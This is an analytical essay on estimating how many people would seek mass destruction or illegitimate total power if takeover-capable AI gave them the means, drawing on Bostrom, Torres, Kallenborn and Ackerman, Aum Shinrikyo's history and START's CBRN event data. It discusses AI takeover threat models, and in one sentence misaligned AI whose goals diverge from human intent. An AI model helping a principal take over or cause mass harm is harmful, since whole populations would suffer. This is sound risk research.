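# How many people would seek mass destruction or illegitimate total power if they had the means

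## Why the number of people who would try matters

Some people have wanted to kill a large part of humanity, and others have wanted to rule a country or the whole world with no checks on their power. Nearly all of them lacked the means. If a cheap technology one day provided the means, the risk of catastrophe would depend a good deal on how many people had such aims.

Mass destruction here means killing a large part of humanity or causing civilisation to collapse. The most extreme form is omnicide, the killing of all human beings. Illegitimate total power means control of a state or the world that is gained outside accepted rules and has no effective checks. The two aims seldom go together, because a ruler needs people to rule.

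Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. A takeover-capable AI could overpower the institutions defending against it if somebody directed it to do so. An AI system's principal is the person or group whose instructions it serves, and a malicious principal would direct it towards mass destruction or illegitimate total power. Takeover-capable AI remains hypothetical. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, separates mass harm by malicious people from harm by misaligned systems, whose goals diverge from human intent, and from harm through plain failure. The number of people who would try bears only on the first of these risks, since a misaligned system could cause harm even if every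 principal meant well.

### Wanting, being able, and counting

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two imaginary worlds. World A has many weapons powerful enough to destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them, but the inhabitants are peaceniks. World B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can reach, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. World B looks safer if we consider only weapons and access, so anyone estimating the risk also has to consider whether the people with access would want to use the weapons.

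In real cases, the intent to cause mass destruction and the means to do it often occur separately. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, but he had no way of doing it (FJehn, 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*). A president of the United States has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and none has ordered one since 1945.

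Estimating how many people want mass destruction or illegitimate total power requires a base rate, which is how often something happens in a defined population over a defined time, before considering the details of a particular case. An insurer who has never visited a certain bakery can still price its fire policy using the share of all bakeries that burned last year. Bakeries are then the insurer's reference class. The choice of class matters because the same shop is also a wooden building and a business in its first year, and each of those classes has its own rate of fires.

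Rates of rare human acts are usually calculated per person-year, with person-years counted as the number of people multiplied by the years of observation. In an invented example, two serious attempts among 10,000 people over fifty years, or 500,000 person-years, would give a rate of one attempt per 250,000 person-years. Dividing the known attempts at mass destruction by the person-years of all adults, of members of violent groups, or of heads of government would give rates orders of magnitude apart. The right denominator depends on the access population, meaning the people or organisations able to direct the technology in question.

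### Easy nukes

The best-known argument that a tiny number of willing people could be enough to cause mass destruction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts from the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb needs material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, which became clear only after Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Partly for that reason, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and nobody believed that a non-state group had ever possessed one.

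Suppose instead that some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. Bostrom argues that Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it, and soon any inventive science student could have. Governments might have closed physics departments, then confiscated batteries and glass, then searched private homes. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

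The story illustrates what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He calls the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves" the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

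How few people it would take to cause a catastrophe depends on the tool. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. In the first, the team makes a single small nuclear device, which might not threaten civilisation because most cities would plausibly survive. In the second, it makes a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation to fall within a few years in that case, since only one team anywhere has to succeed. Takeover-capable AI resembles the second case, because one such system in the wrong hands would by definition be enough to take over, at least if its rivals and defenders had nothing to match it.

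The number of people who have the means matters in the same way. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it, a handful of such actors is not so alarming. If a hundred million people had the means, about a hundred would be willing to use them at the same rate.

Bostrom says it "almost follows" from the law of large numbers that the fraction is as high as one in a million, or one in a billion. By that theorem, the share of cases in a large sample settles near the underlying chance. He also assumes that any randomly selected person has a "small but appreciable chance" of being motivated to destroy a city, for example by ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He adds that one attack would give many more people the idea. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the chance being "appreciable".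 If it were one in a trillion, there would most likely be no such person among eight billion people.

### The argument as premises

Put in terms of AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build takeover-capable AI.
2. Many people or organisations will be able to direct such a system, and neither its safeguards nor the police will stop a malicious principal in time.
3. Some fraction of them would direct it towards mass destruction or illegitimate total power.
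4. The access population is so large that this fraction amounts to at least one principal who tries.
5. A single attempt would probably succeed.

If all five premises hold, catastrophe is likely. A base rate tests premise 3, on willingness, and is also used in premise 4, which is the willing fraction multiplied by the number of people with access. It has no bearing on whether anyone can build the tool or whether an attempt would work.

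The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, regards the existence of the tool as a crux of the debate. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even with present-day policing and government. He does not claim to know which is true, and the historical record cannot settle it either. Nielsen imagines a planet whose sands could burn but whose atmosphere smothers ordinary fires, so fire is practically unknown there. Its inhabitants could live safely for ages, until one of them understood enough chemistry to set the whole surface alight. Their long safety before then would show only that nobody had yet understood the danger.

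Premise 3 also combines two groups of people who should be counted separately. Members of the apocalyptic residual would accept their own ruin, while would-be dictators expect to gain, and power is among the ordinary self-interested motives that Bostrom attributes to "many actors". The fraction of people who would take total power if an obedient machine could give it to them could well be much larger than the fraction who would end the world, and evidence about one fraction is poor evidence about the other.

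Both fractions may change over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people, since some people become radicalised and others leave the group. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant share of the residual, so heavy surveillance meant to contain it might enlarge it. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, so the proposal is only a conjecture, though one worth testing. If he is even partly right, a base rate from one period could be wrong for the next.

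Wide access would not be safe even if malice were rare, because people could also cause destruction by accident. Torres imagines a world of ten billion in which 500 people each hold a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally pressing it. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is about 99 per cent.

### Three answers

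Bostrom argues that someone would surely try, because human character is so diverse that some fraction of people will choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and in his view would probably have used them. Torres argues that the record of past plots may understate the problem, because some people become dangerous only once the means exist. For example, a strict negative utilitarian, who believes that morality consists in minimising suffering, might conclude that a world without people is best. Such a person has no reason to plot while plotting is hopeless, and so would not appear in the record.

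Sceptics reply that people who are both willing and able are very rare. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is among the best-known critics of doomsday forecasts in general. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he complains that the list of existential menaces has "ballooned" and says that moaning about doom will not make the world safer. The more specific case for rarity rests on terrorists' aims and abilities. Torres concedes that most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for terrorist groups with both the motive and the capability to destroy humanity and, FJehn reports, found none, though they thought such groups might plausibly appear in future.

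That finding is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about a world with takeover-capable AI, because the AI would supply the ability. It would then matter how many people are willing, regardless of ability, and a search for people who are both willing and able does not reveal that. Thousands may be willing and none able, or hardly anybody may be willing. In the second case the sceptics are right, and better tools would not change that.

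Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, thinks both camps are looking at the wrong actors. In a 2021 BBC article, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to one source, "secretive, unchecked, power". He has since said, in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, that these threats come from a very small number of wealthy and powerful groups, including the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry, not from human nature. FJehn shares this view and notes that two countries hold almost 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons and that very few companies build powerful new AI models.

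A model of biological risk by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) gives some theoretical support to the institutional view. They describe an attack as a chain of steps, including having the idea, testing, evading capture and reaching global scale, and resources help at every step. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four steps, and an amateur has a one-in-ten chance at each while an institution has an eight-in-ten chance. One amateur in 10,000 would succeed, against about 41 per cent of institutions, so one malicious institution would be a greater danger than a thousand malicious amateurs. If a new tool raised the amateur's chance to one in two at each step, one amateur in sixteen would succeed, or about sixty in a thousand. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that their result may change if technology makes the steps considerably easier, and a widely available takeover-capable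 AI would be an extreme case of that.

Most of the institutions Kemp describes do not intend to cause ruin. They take risks for profit or because a competitor would, and counting malicious people will not capture those risks. His argument still bears on the count in two ways. First, while powerful AI remains expensive, the first people with access will be developers, their staff and governments, whose rate of malice may differ from the general public's. Second, individuals lead institutions, and some may be malicious. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin did some of the worst things in history because they combined malevolent personalities with great institutional power. Past rulers and would-be rulers may therefore be a better reference class than terrorists for estimating how many people would seek illegitimate total power.

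### From argument to estimate

Published quantitative estimates of the willing fraction are few. Torres found "surprisingly little discussion" in 2016 of who would destroy the world if the means were available, and Ćirković later made much the same complaint about the apocalyptic residual. Anyone who wants a number has to assemble it, in roughly this order:

1. Decide which aims and which acts count, and check them against documented cases, where apocalyptic talk and real intent often come apart.
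2. Count the groups and individuals who sought weapons capable of mass casualties, and correct for the cases that nobody recorded.
3. Count attempts to seize unlimited political power, including those by leaders already in office.
4. See what surveys and personality measures can add about people who never acted.
5. Examine people who already hold dangerous access, including the staff and leaders of AI developers.
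6. Ask whether easier means would draw out more attempts than the past record contains.
7. Combine the attempt rate with the access population and the years of exposure to get the chance that at least one person tries.

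## Who counts, and what the documented cases show

Counting the people who would seek mass destruction requires a rule for who qualifies. Including all terrorists would be far too broad, since most have goals that depend on humanity surviving. A rule limited to people who want to kill everybody would leave out a sect that hoped to see most of humanity die and then rule the survivors. Researchers have proposed several rules since 2016, and some of the best-known cases meet one but not another.

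### The doomsday button

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button" and asks what sort of person would push it. Someone who wanted human extinction would have to place no value on surviving the catastrophe and want everyone else dead, a combination Torres calls "true omnicide". Most states and political terrorists value their own survival. Suicide bombers usually do too in the sense that matters here, since they die so that their group can live on.

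Torres uses "stagnation" to mean a permanent and severe fall in the quality of life, short of extinction. Wanting stagnation is less extreme than wanting extinction, because a person who wants it may hope to survive or may not want to kill anyone. A tyrant who captured a world government would cause stagnation, so illegitimate total power belongs in this category.

Torres then sorts the possible button-pushers into five classes:

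- Superintelligence, an AI system that has become an agent with goals of its own.
- Idiosyncratic actors, who have private grievances, such as school shooters. Torres suspects that this class has the most potential members.
- Ecoterrorists, who think the planet would be better off without people or without industry.
- Religious terrorists, above all those who believe they are fighting the last battle of history.
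- Rogue states, which are unlikely to want extinction but might want to rule everyone.

According to FJehn's summary, Torres's 2018 papers give a slightly different list that includes hostile extraterrestrials and "misguided moral actors", mainly negative utilitarians. A count of malicious principals excludes superintelligence and extraterrestrials.

The button test is useful because it separates willingness from ability, but Torres has to apply it to people who never had a button. Torres thinks that Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, the Columbine killers, would have pushed it, and that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, probably would have. But the button does something different in each case. Harris and Klebold's kills everybody, Lee's sterilises everybody, and Kaczynski's brings down technological civilisation while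 leaving people alive. All three answers are also guesses that no further research could confirm.

Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmentalist, is a rare example of someone who said publicly that he would cause mass death if he could. He said that he would press a button, and sacrifice himself without hesitating, if it meant that millions of people would die. Even that falls far short of killing everyone, since a few million people are well under one per cent of humanity.

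### Goals and motives

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated what such people want from why they want it. The paper distinguishes four goals:

1. Killing a large portion of the human population.
2. Destroying civilisation.
3. Triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war.
4. Causing human extinction.

A person can have several of these goals, but many people have only one as their ultimate aim. Motives are largely independent of goals. Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group, both claimed to act for nature, but he wanted to end industrial society and the group wants to end humanity. The goal matters more than the motive for estimating how many people would attempt mass destruction, because the goal determines how many people would die if the attempt worked.

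The third goal is unusual because a group that wants to start a war expects other people to do most of the killing, so it could believe that a modest weapon was enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, doubt that starting a war this way would be easy, since the group would have to understand what leads states to fight and how to manipulate them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who both study terrorism and unconventional weapons, concentrate on motives, and they treat individuals and groups differently. Like Bostrom, they argue from sheer numbers that at least a handful of individuals will want to exterminate humanity, whether out of despair, delusion or some private creed. A group is harder to assemble. Its members need a shared reason, and the ordinary routes into terrorism, such as family obligation, romance or a taste for thrills, would seldom carry anybody as far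 as destroying the world. That leaves ideology, and Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three that could take a group there:

- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. It occurs at the extremes of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some UFO sects. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only its activist form as dangerous, in which believers think that they must bring the end about themselves. Passive believers prepare and wait.
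- Extreme environmentalism is the belief that people, or at least their civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- Strong negative utilitarianism seems to recommend what the philosopher R. N. Smart in 1958 called a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end suffering by ending everyone. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it.

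As long as an attack takes several people, they need a shared ideology, which filters out people who can't win others over to their beliefs. If a takeover-capable AI could do the work of the other attackers, someone whose beliefs no one else shares would no longer have to convince anyone.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe existential terrorists as people who aim at extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, but they define existential terrorism as action that might lead to such harm "intentionally or unintentionally". The wider definition makes sense for assessing risk, because a group could wreck an effort to stop some other disaster without wanting the world to end. It would distort a count of malicious people, though, by including those who do not intend such harm. A nuclear bomb in New York would fall outside the narrower definition because, although it would be a catastrophe for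 the city, Kallenborn and Ackerman do not think it would be a global one, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences.

### A ladder of commitment

A goal alone does not show that somebody would act on it. The cases below are therefore also graded by how far the people involved went, on a ladder with four rungs:

1. Said it: they declared, in public or in private, that they wanted mass destruction.
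2. Planned it: they worked out roughly who would do what, and to whom.
3. Sought the means: they spent money or effort, or broke the law, to get something that they believed would do the job.
4. Attempted it: they used what they had, expecting mass destruction to follow.

The third and fourth rungs depend on what people believed their weapons could do. Counting only weapons that could really end civilisation would exclude nearly every historical case, and the count would again measure ability rather than willingness. Someone who seeks a weapon believing it will work shows willingness, however foolish the belief.

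The rung also has to match the goal. Harris wanted to kill mankind, but he attempted a massacre at one school. He and Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher, and Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the main bombs had exploded. Harris took no step towards killing mankind beyond writing about it in his diaries. Counting him as an attempted omnicide would wrongly combine his goal with an attempt at something much smaller.

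### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo climbed further up this ladder than any other group with an apocalyptic creed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account of its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing imprisoned members in Tokyo, some of them on death row, and a larger team later joined him. The prison limited each meeting to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of the biological programme was unwilling to talk. Danzig and colleagues warn that their informants had gaps in their memories and sometimes gave incorrect information.

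The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up poor and nearly blind, worked as an acupuncturist and failed to get into university. In 1984 he opened a yoga studio in Tokyo. The next year he began to say he had a mission to save the world, and in 1987 he took the name Shoko Asahara and called his group Aum Shinrikyo. His early sermons forbade killing. He taught that disaster was coming but that believers could avert it if at least 30,000 of them gave up ordinary life and reached enlightenment. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers, including 390 monks and nuns. From 1988 he taught that only the chosen would be saved. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek sums up the change as a move from averting the apocalypse, to surviving it, to hastening it. Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his account is not independent of it.

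The people who later ran the weapons programmes were well educated. Hideo Murai had a physics degree and had worked in research at a steel company. Seiichi Endo had done postgraduate research on viruses, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. In the short biographies by Danzig and colleagues, none of them joined Aum to hurt anyone. Murai read Aum's publications on yoga and psychic powers and left his job. Nakagawa and Tsuchiya wanted someone to explain strange experiences they had had, such as altered states of consciousness.

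Members also funded the sect. Monks and nuns had to hand over everything they owned, and recruits paid several thousand dollars each to drink a vial of Asahara's blood in one initiation. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

Aum's first murder victim was one of its own members. In September 1988 a follower drowned during religious training, and Asahara's circle secretly burned the body because a scandal would have endangered Aum's application for legal status as a religion. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man, saw the cover-up and wanted to leave, and in February 1989 five senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders. That April Asahara preached a doctrine that would justify the murder. He said an enlightened person could rightly kill somebody who was piling up bad karma, since death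 would spare the victim a worse fate in the next life. In November 1989 his men murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for families who wanted their children back, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

Nakagawa took part in those murders three months after becoming a monk. He told Danzig's team that afterwards he was nervous and depressed, and that Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month while videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. He came out calm. When the team asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

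By 1989, according to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara had decided to hasten Armageddon rather than wait to become its victim. He still saw the parliamentary election of February 1990 as a chance to control Japan without attacking anybody, and reasoned that losing would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction. But he told his followers that Aum needed political power to prevent Armageddon. The sect put up 25 candidates and spent about seven million dollars. Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes, and no candidate won a seat. He blamed an international conspiracy, and Danzig and colleagues think the defeat hardened his belief that the public was not worth saving.

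Within months, Aum had released what it believed was a biological weapon at several places, including parliament, the imperial palace and two American naval bases. The material harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice the attack. Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a seminar on a distant island so that they could escape a coming disaster. This is the best evidence that he expected mass deaths, because he would have had little reason to move his followers if he believed the weapon was useless. It is not conclusive, because he may have held the seminar to gain recruits. About a thousand people came, many of them took vows there, and prophesying doom was a proven way to recruit.

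Aum also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium, and some of its members searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for a way to cause earthquakes. Its biological programme never made anybody ill, as far as Danzig and Bleek could establish, but its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which Aum used to kill people more than once. On 20 March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 went to hospital. Time's *Why Japan's Terror Cult Still Has Appeal* describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cause mayhem and distract the police, who were investigating the sect. If that is right, Aum's deadliest attack was meant to protect the sect, and its serious attempt at mass destruction was the one in 1990 that nobody noticed.

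Aum had money, scientists and several years, but it still fell far short of what Asahara wanted. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of this to how the sect worked. A small group of leaders did nearly all the important work, which kept it secret but cut them off from more skilled people. The strict hierarchy got projects started and funded quickly, but it left technical decisions to people who were badly placed to make them. Bleek adds that the group had a short attention span and tended to skip over technical difficulties. The police were slow to act, but they did disrupt the program. When they arrested three leaders in 1990 over a land purchase, Aum thought a raid was starting and dismantled its weapons facilities.

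Despite these failures, Danzig and colleagues are not optimistic. Aum persisted through accidents and setbacks, and Nakagawa believed it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. His forecast deserves some caution because he was a convicted man who had taken part in the plan.

Aum could be counted as one group or as 10,000 members, but few of those members knowingly took part in the killing. Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out its crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were helping with. A dozen is about one member in 800. Asahara may have been the only one who formed the aim for himself, because the others seem to have wanted enlightenment and then done as he told them. The dozen are relevant to estimating how many people would help a malicious leader, and the single founder to estimating how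 many would give such orders to an obedient machine.

### Whether Aum wanted to destroy the world

Torres lists Aum among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". Kallenborn and Ackerman say that Asahara wanted to incite an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. According to FJehn's summary of his 2003 work, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of the sect in and out of prison, did not think that annihilating humanity was ever their goal. In his account, talk of the apocalypse gave members' lives meaning. They expected others to cause a nuclear catastrophe, believed that Aum would bring them through it, and hoped to help rebuild the world and to hold power in Japan.

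The two sides agree that Aum expected survivors. Asahara taught that his followers would live, and a sect that means to rule the survivors does not want extinction. The US State Department wrote that the sect "aims to take over Japan and then the world", in a text reproduced in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000).

Juergensmeyer and Danzig's team differ over whether Aum meant to cause Armageddon or only to live through it. Juergensmeyer's interviews are good evidence of what followers believed but weaker evidence of what Asahara was planning, since he lied to his followers about the election and most of them knew little of the weapons. People who had attended the planning meetings told Danzig's team that Asahara chose to bring Armageddon forward. The 1990 releases fit that account and are hard to explain if the sect was merely waiting. The World Religions and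 Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* also reports that the sect asserted around 1990 that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world and punish wrongdoers.

Aum sought mass destruction but not true omnicide. Its leader, Asahara, wanted both to destroy and to rule, although these are generally the aims of different people. He first tried to win power through an election and turned to destruction when voters rejected him, still expecting to rule whatever was left.

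### Other groups and individuals

RISE, a small radical group, came closer to wanting extinction. It wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a cadre of enlightened revolutionaries, and its founders tried to get biological agents. Police in Chicago broke up the group in 1972 before it could attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman use RISE to show that a motive limits the choice of weapon, since people who mean to repopulate the Earth need it to stay habitable. They classify RISE as environmentalist, though its plan for a purified new population would fit cathartic utopianism just as well.

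The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord was an American far-right militia led by James Ellison. He believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war between white Europeans and everybody else, and that starting the war would bring Christ back sooner. When federal agents besieged the group's compound in Arkansas in 1985, they found a store of cyanide. No militia could have kept enough poison to kill a large part of humanity, but Ellison believed that the war and then God would do the rest of the killing. The group therefore reaches the third rung judged by its leader's beliefs, but barely reaches the first judged by what its weapons could do.

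The Gaia Liberation Front is known only for its statements. In its manifesto, it calls humankind an "alien species" and says that its mission is the extinction of all humans. Neither Kallenborn and Ackerman nor FJehn reports any plan or act. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also seeks human extinction but rejects violence and coercion. Omnicide means killing, so people who only hope that everyone will stop having children do not belong in the count.

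James Lee is harder to classify. He wanted births to stop, and he took hostages at gunpoint to demand television programmes that would teach people to "reverse human civilization". Police shot him dead. Taking hostages could not have stopped births or reversed civilization, and he did not think it would. Kaczynski is hard to classify for the same reason. According to Torres, he never intended his bombs to bring down industrial society, but expected a revolution to do so.

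Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and killed thousands of people, so it ranks near the top of any list based on deeds alone. But it aimed to impose Islamic law around the world, and Torres says it wanted to change humanity, not destroy it. It belongs among groups that would use such weapons for a political purpose. Whether it also sought illegitimate total power depends on how seriously we take its ambition to impose one law on everybody.

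Torres has classified Islamic State in both ways. *Agential Risks*, published in August 2016, lists the group with Aum among the movements close to omnicide, because its followers believed that their caliph was the eighth of twelve before the end of the world and that a battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq would begin the final events. In December of the same year, Torres wrote that weapons of total destruction would interfere with Islamic State's vision of Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions have some basis, since the group's prophecy foretold the end of the world but the group also collected taxes and governed cities. Whether a researcher counts Islamic State therefore depends on whether they classify groups by their prophecies or their policies.

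Some sects have wanted only their own members to die. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft behind a comet. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention the group as an example of cathartic utopianism, but it attacked nobody. Torres observed in 2016 that no notable group had ever wanted both to die and to kill everyone else, but thought that one might still appear.

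The 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, comes closer to that combination than most cases. FJehn attributes it to efilism, an ideology that opposes birth because life involves suffering. It is the closest any attack has come so far to the spirit of the world-exploder, which Kallenborn and Ackerman had known only as a philosopher's example two years earlier. Only the bomber died. He chose a target that symbolized new life, but his explosives could have destroyed a building at most. The bombing is therefore evidence that people will kill for such a view, but it was not an attempt to put that view fully into practice.

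The FBI now has a category, "nihilistic violent extremism", for crimes motivated by hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. That wish resembles Torres's second goal, but counts of these cases would be a poor basis for estimating a rate. The category also includes online networks that push children to hurt themselves, and an investigator can apply the label to someone who wants society to collapse but has done nothing to bring that about.

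### Apocalyptic words and false positives

Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, warned in 2020 that researchers apply the term "apocalyptic terrorism" too freely. According to FJehn, he argued that the category is deceptive and produces false positives, groups that carry the label but don't have the aim. Members of groups such as Islamic State argue about how near the end of the world is. Leaders use the theme to gain bargaining power, attract recruits or stop people from leaving in hard times, and how much they talk about it changes with their fortunes.

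Belief in an approaching end is also very common among peaceful people. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Tens of millions of people therefore held a belief that, in an activist form, has motivated some of the worst groups, but almost none of them tried to hasten his return.

False positives distort an estimate most when real cases are rare. Suppose that five of 1,000 violent groups want mass destruction, and that an analyst identifies all five but also mislabels 3 per cent of the rest. The analyst's list will have about 35 names, 30 of them mistakes. A rate calculated from that list would be about seven times the true rate.

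The opposite error is also possible, again with Aum. In 1986 an observer would have found a yoga group that preached against killing, but by 1990 the group was trying to poison Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues found Aum's intentions difficult to establish even afterwards, with access to the people involved, and think it would have been much harder at the time. Aum existed under Asahara for about a decade but wanted mass destruction for only the last six years or so, so a rate per group-year should count only those years as dangerous.

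### What happens when the definition tightens

The table below lists eleven cases that appear in discussions of world-ending violence, which is the loosest test. Nine remain if a case must have one of Torres's four goals, which excludes Al-Qaeda and Heaven's Gate. If Meggitt is right that Islamic State's prophecies were largely a tool, eight remain. Only three of these, Aum, RISE and Ellison's militia, took steps towards their goal, and only Aum made an attempt. No case remains if the attempt must also have aimed to kill everyone, including the attacker.

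These eleven are the famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. The size of the drop still matters, because a researcher could defend any of these counts, and each would give a very different attempt rate. For estimating how many people would misuse a takeover-capable AI, the three that went beyond words seem the most sensible core. Counting only actual attempts would exclude people whom only the police or their own incompetence stopped, while counting words alone would include people who were never going to act. The boundary is less clear for Harris, Lee and the Palm Springs bomber, who were all ready to kill and to die but lacked the means to do what they said they wanted.

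No case in the table stops at the second rung. People who only make plans probably leave few traces, and they appear in the historical record once they start looking for weapons.

| Case | Goal | Highest rung reached towards that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1989–95 | Hasten an apocalypse that its members would survive and rule after | Attempted it in 1990, harming nobody; killed 13 in Tokyo in 1995, apparently to divert the police |
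| RISE, Chicago, 1972 | Kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth | Sought the means |
| The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, United States, 1980s | Trigger an apocalyptic race war | Sought the means, on its leader's beliefs about what was enough |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Extinction | Said it |
| Eric Harris, Columbine, 1999 | Extinction, according to his diaries | Said it; attempted a massacre at one school |
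| James Lee, United States, 2010 | An end to births and to civilisation | Said it; took hostages |
| Ted Kaczynski, United States, 1978–95 | End industrial civilisation | Said it; his bombs served a smaller purpose |
| Palm Springs bomber, 2025 | An end to births, according to the ideology | Said it; bombed one clinic |
| Islamic State | Apocalyptic war in its prophecies, territory in its policies | Said it, or none, depending on the reading |
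| Al-Qaeda | Worldwide Islamic law, which is none of the four goals | None, though it sought mass-casualty weapons |
| Heaven's Gate, United States, 1997 | Its own members' departure from Earth | None |

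## Counting groups and individuals that sought mass-casualty weapons

The eleven cases above are famous, but estimating a rate requires a count made by the same rules over a known period. The largest public count comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The count covers attacks, attempts and plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. This category is far wider than mass destruction, and includes two men who attacked schoolgirls with acid in Afghanistan as well as Aum Shinrikyo.

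### How START builds its databases

START began collecting its own data because its researchers found little they could use. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, most writing on the subject theorised from a few well-known cases. The existing datasets were too narrow, recorded too little about each event, or treated all sources as equally reliable. START's main database was Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it to other researchers with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START now maintains an updated version online as the CBRN Event Database.

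START counts an event only if the people responsible deliberately used, planned or threatened violence, acted independently of any state (though a state may have helped them), and had an ideological motive. It leaves out incidents with criminal or "personal/idiosyncratic" motives (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci 2014, *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*). This exclusion matters here because Torres suspected that people with private grievances were the largest class of potential button-pushers.

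Ackerman and colleagues sort events into three stages. Plot or pursuit covers everything from a group discussing whether to seek a weapon to a failed attempt to get one. Possession means the group got the material but did not use it, and attack means any use of it. START also records "proto-plots". *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) defines these as events with no evidence of an actual plot, only of something that might precede one, such as a weapons manual that police found or a report that a group had hired a scientist. Many proto-plots would not reach even the first rung of the ladder in the previous section.

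START uses only public material and does not interview investigators, so its staff must judge how reliable each source is. According to Breiger and colleagues, staff rate every source for competence, which depends on its record in the region and subject, and for objectivity about the particular event. For example, a generally measured newspaper that sometimes takes sides on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict gets a lower objectivity rating for its reports on that conflict. Staff then discard the sources that fail either test and count the independent ones that remain. An event with one source, or with several that all repeat the same original, gets the lowest credibility grade. Two independent sources earn the middle grade, and the top grade requires three, or two with opposing biases. In 2016 just over half of the 534 events in the database had the top grade, and the total included the rest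 despite their weaker evidence.

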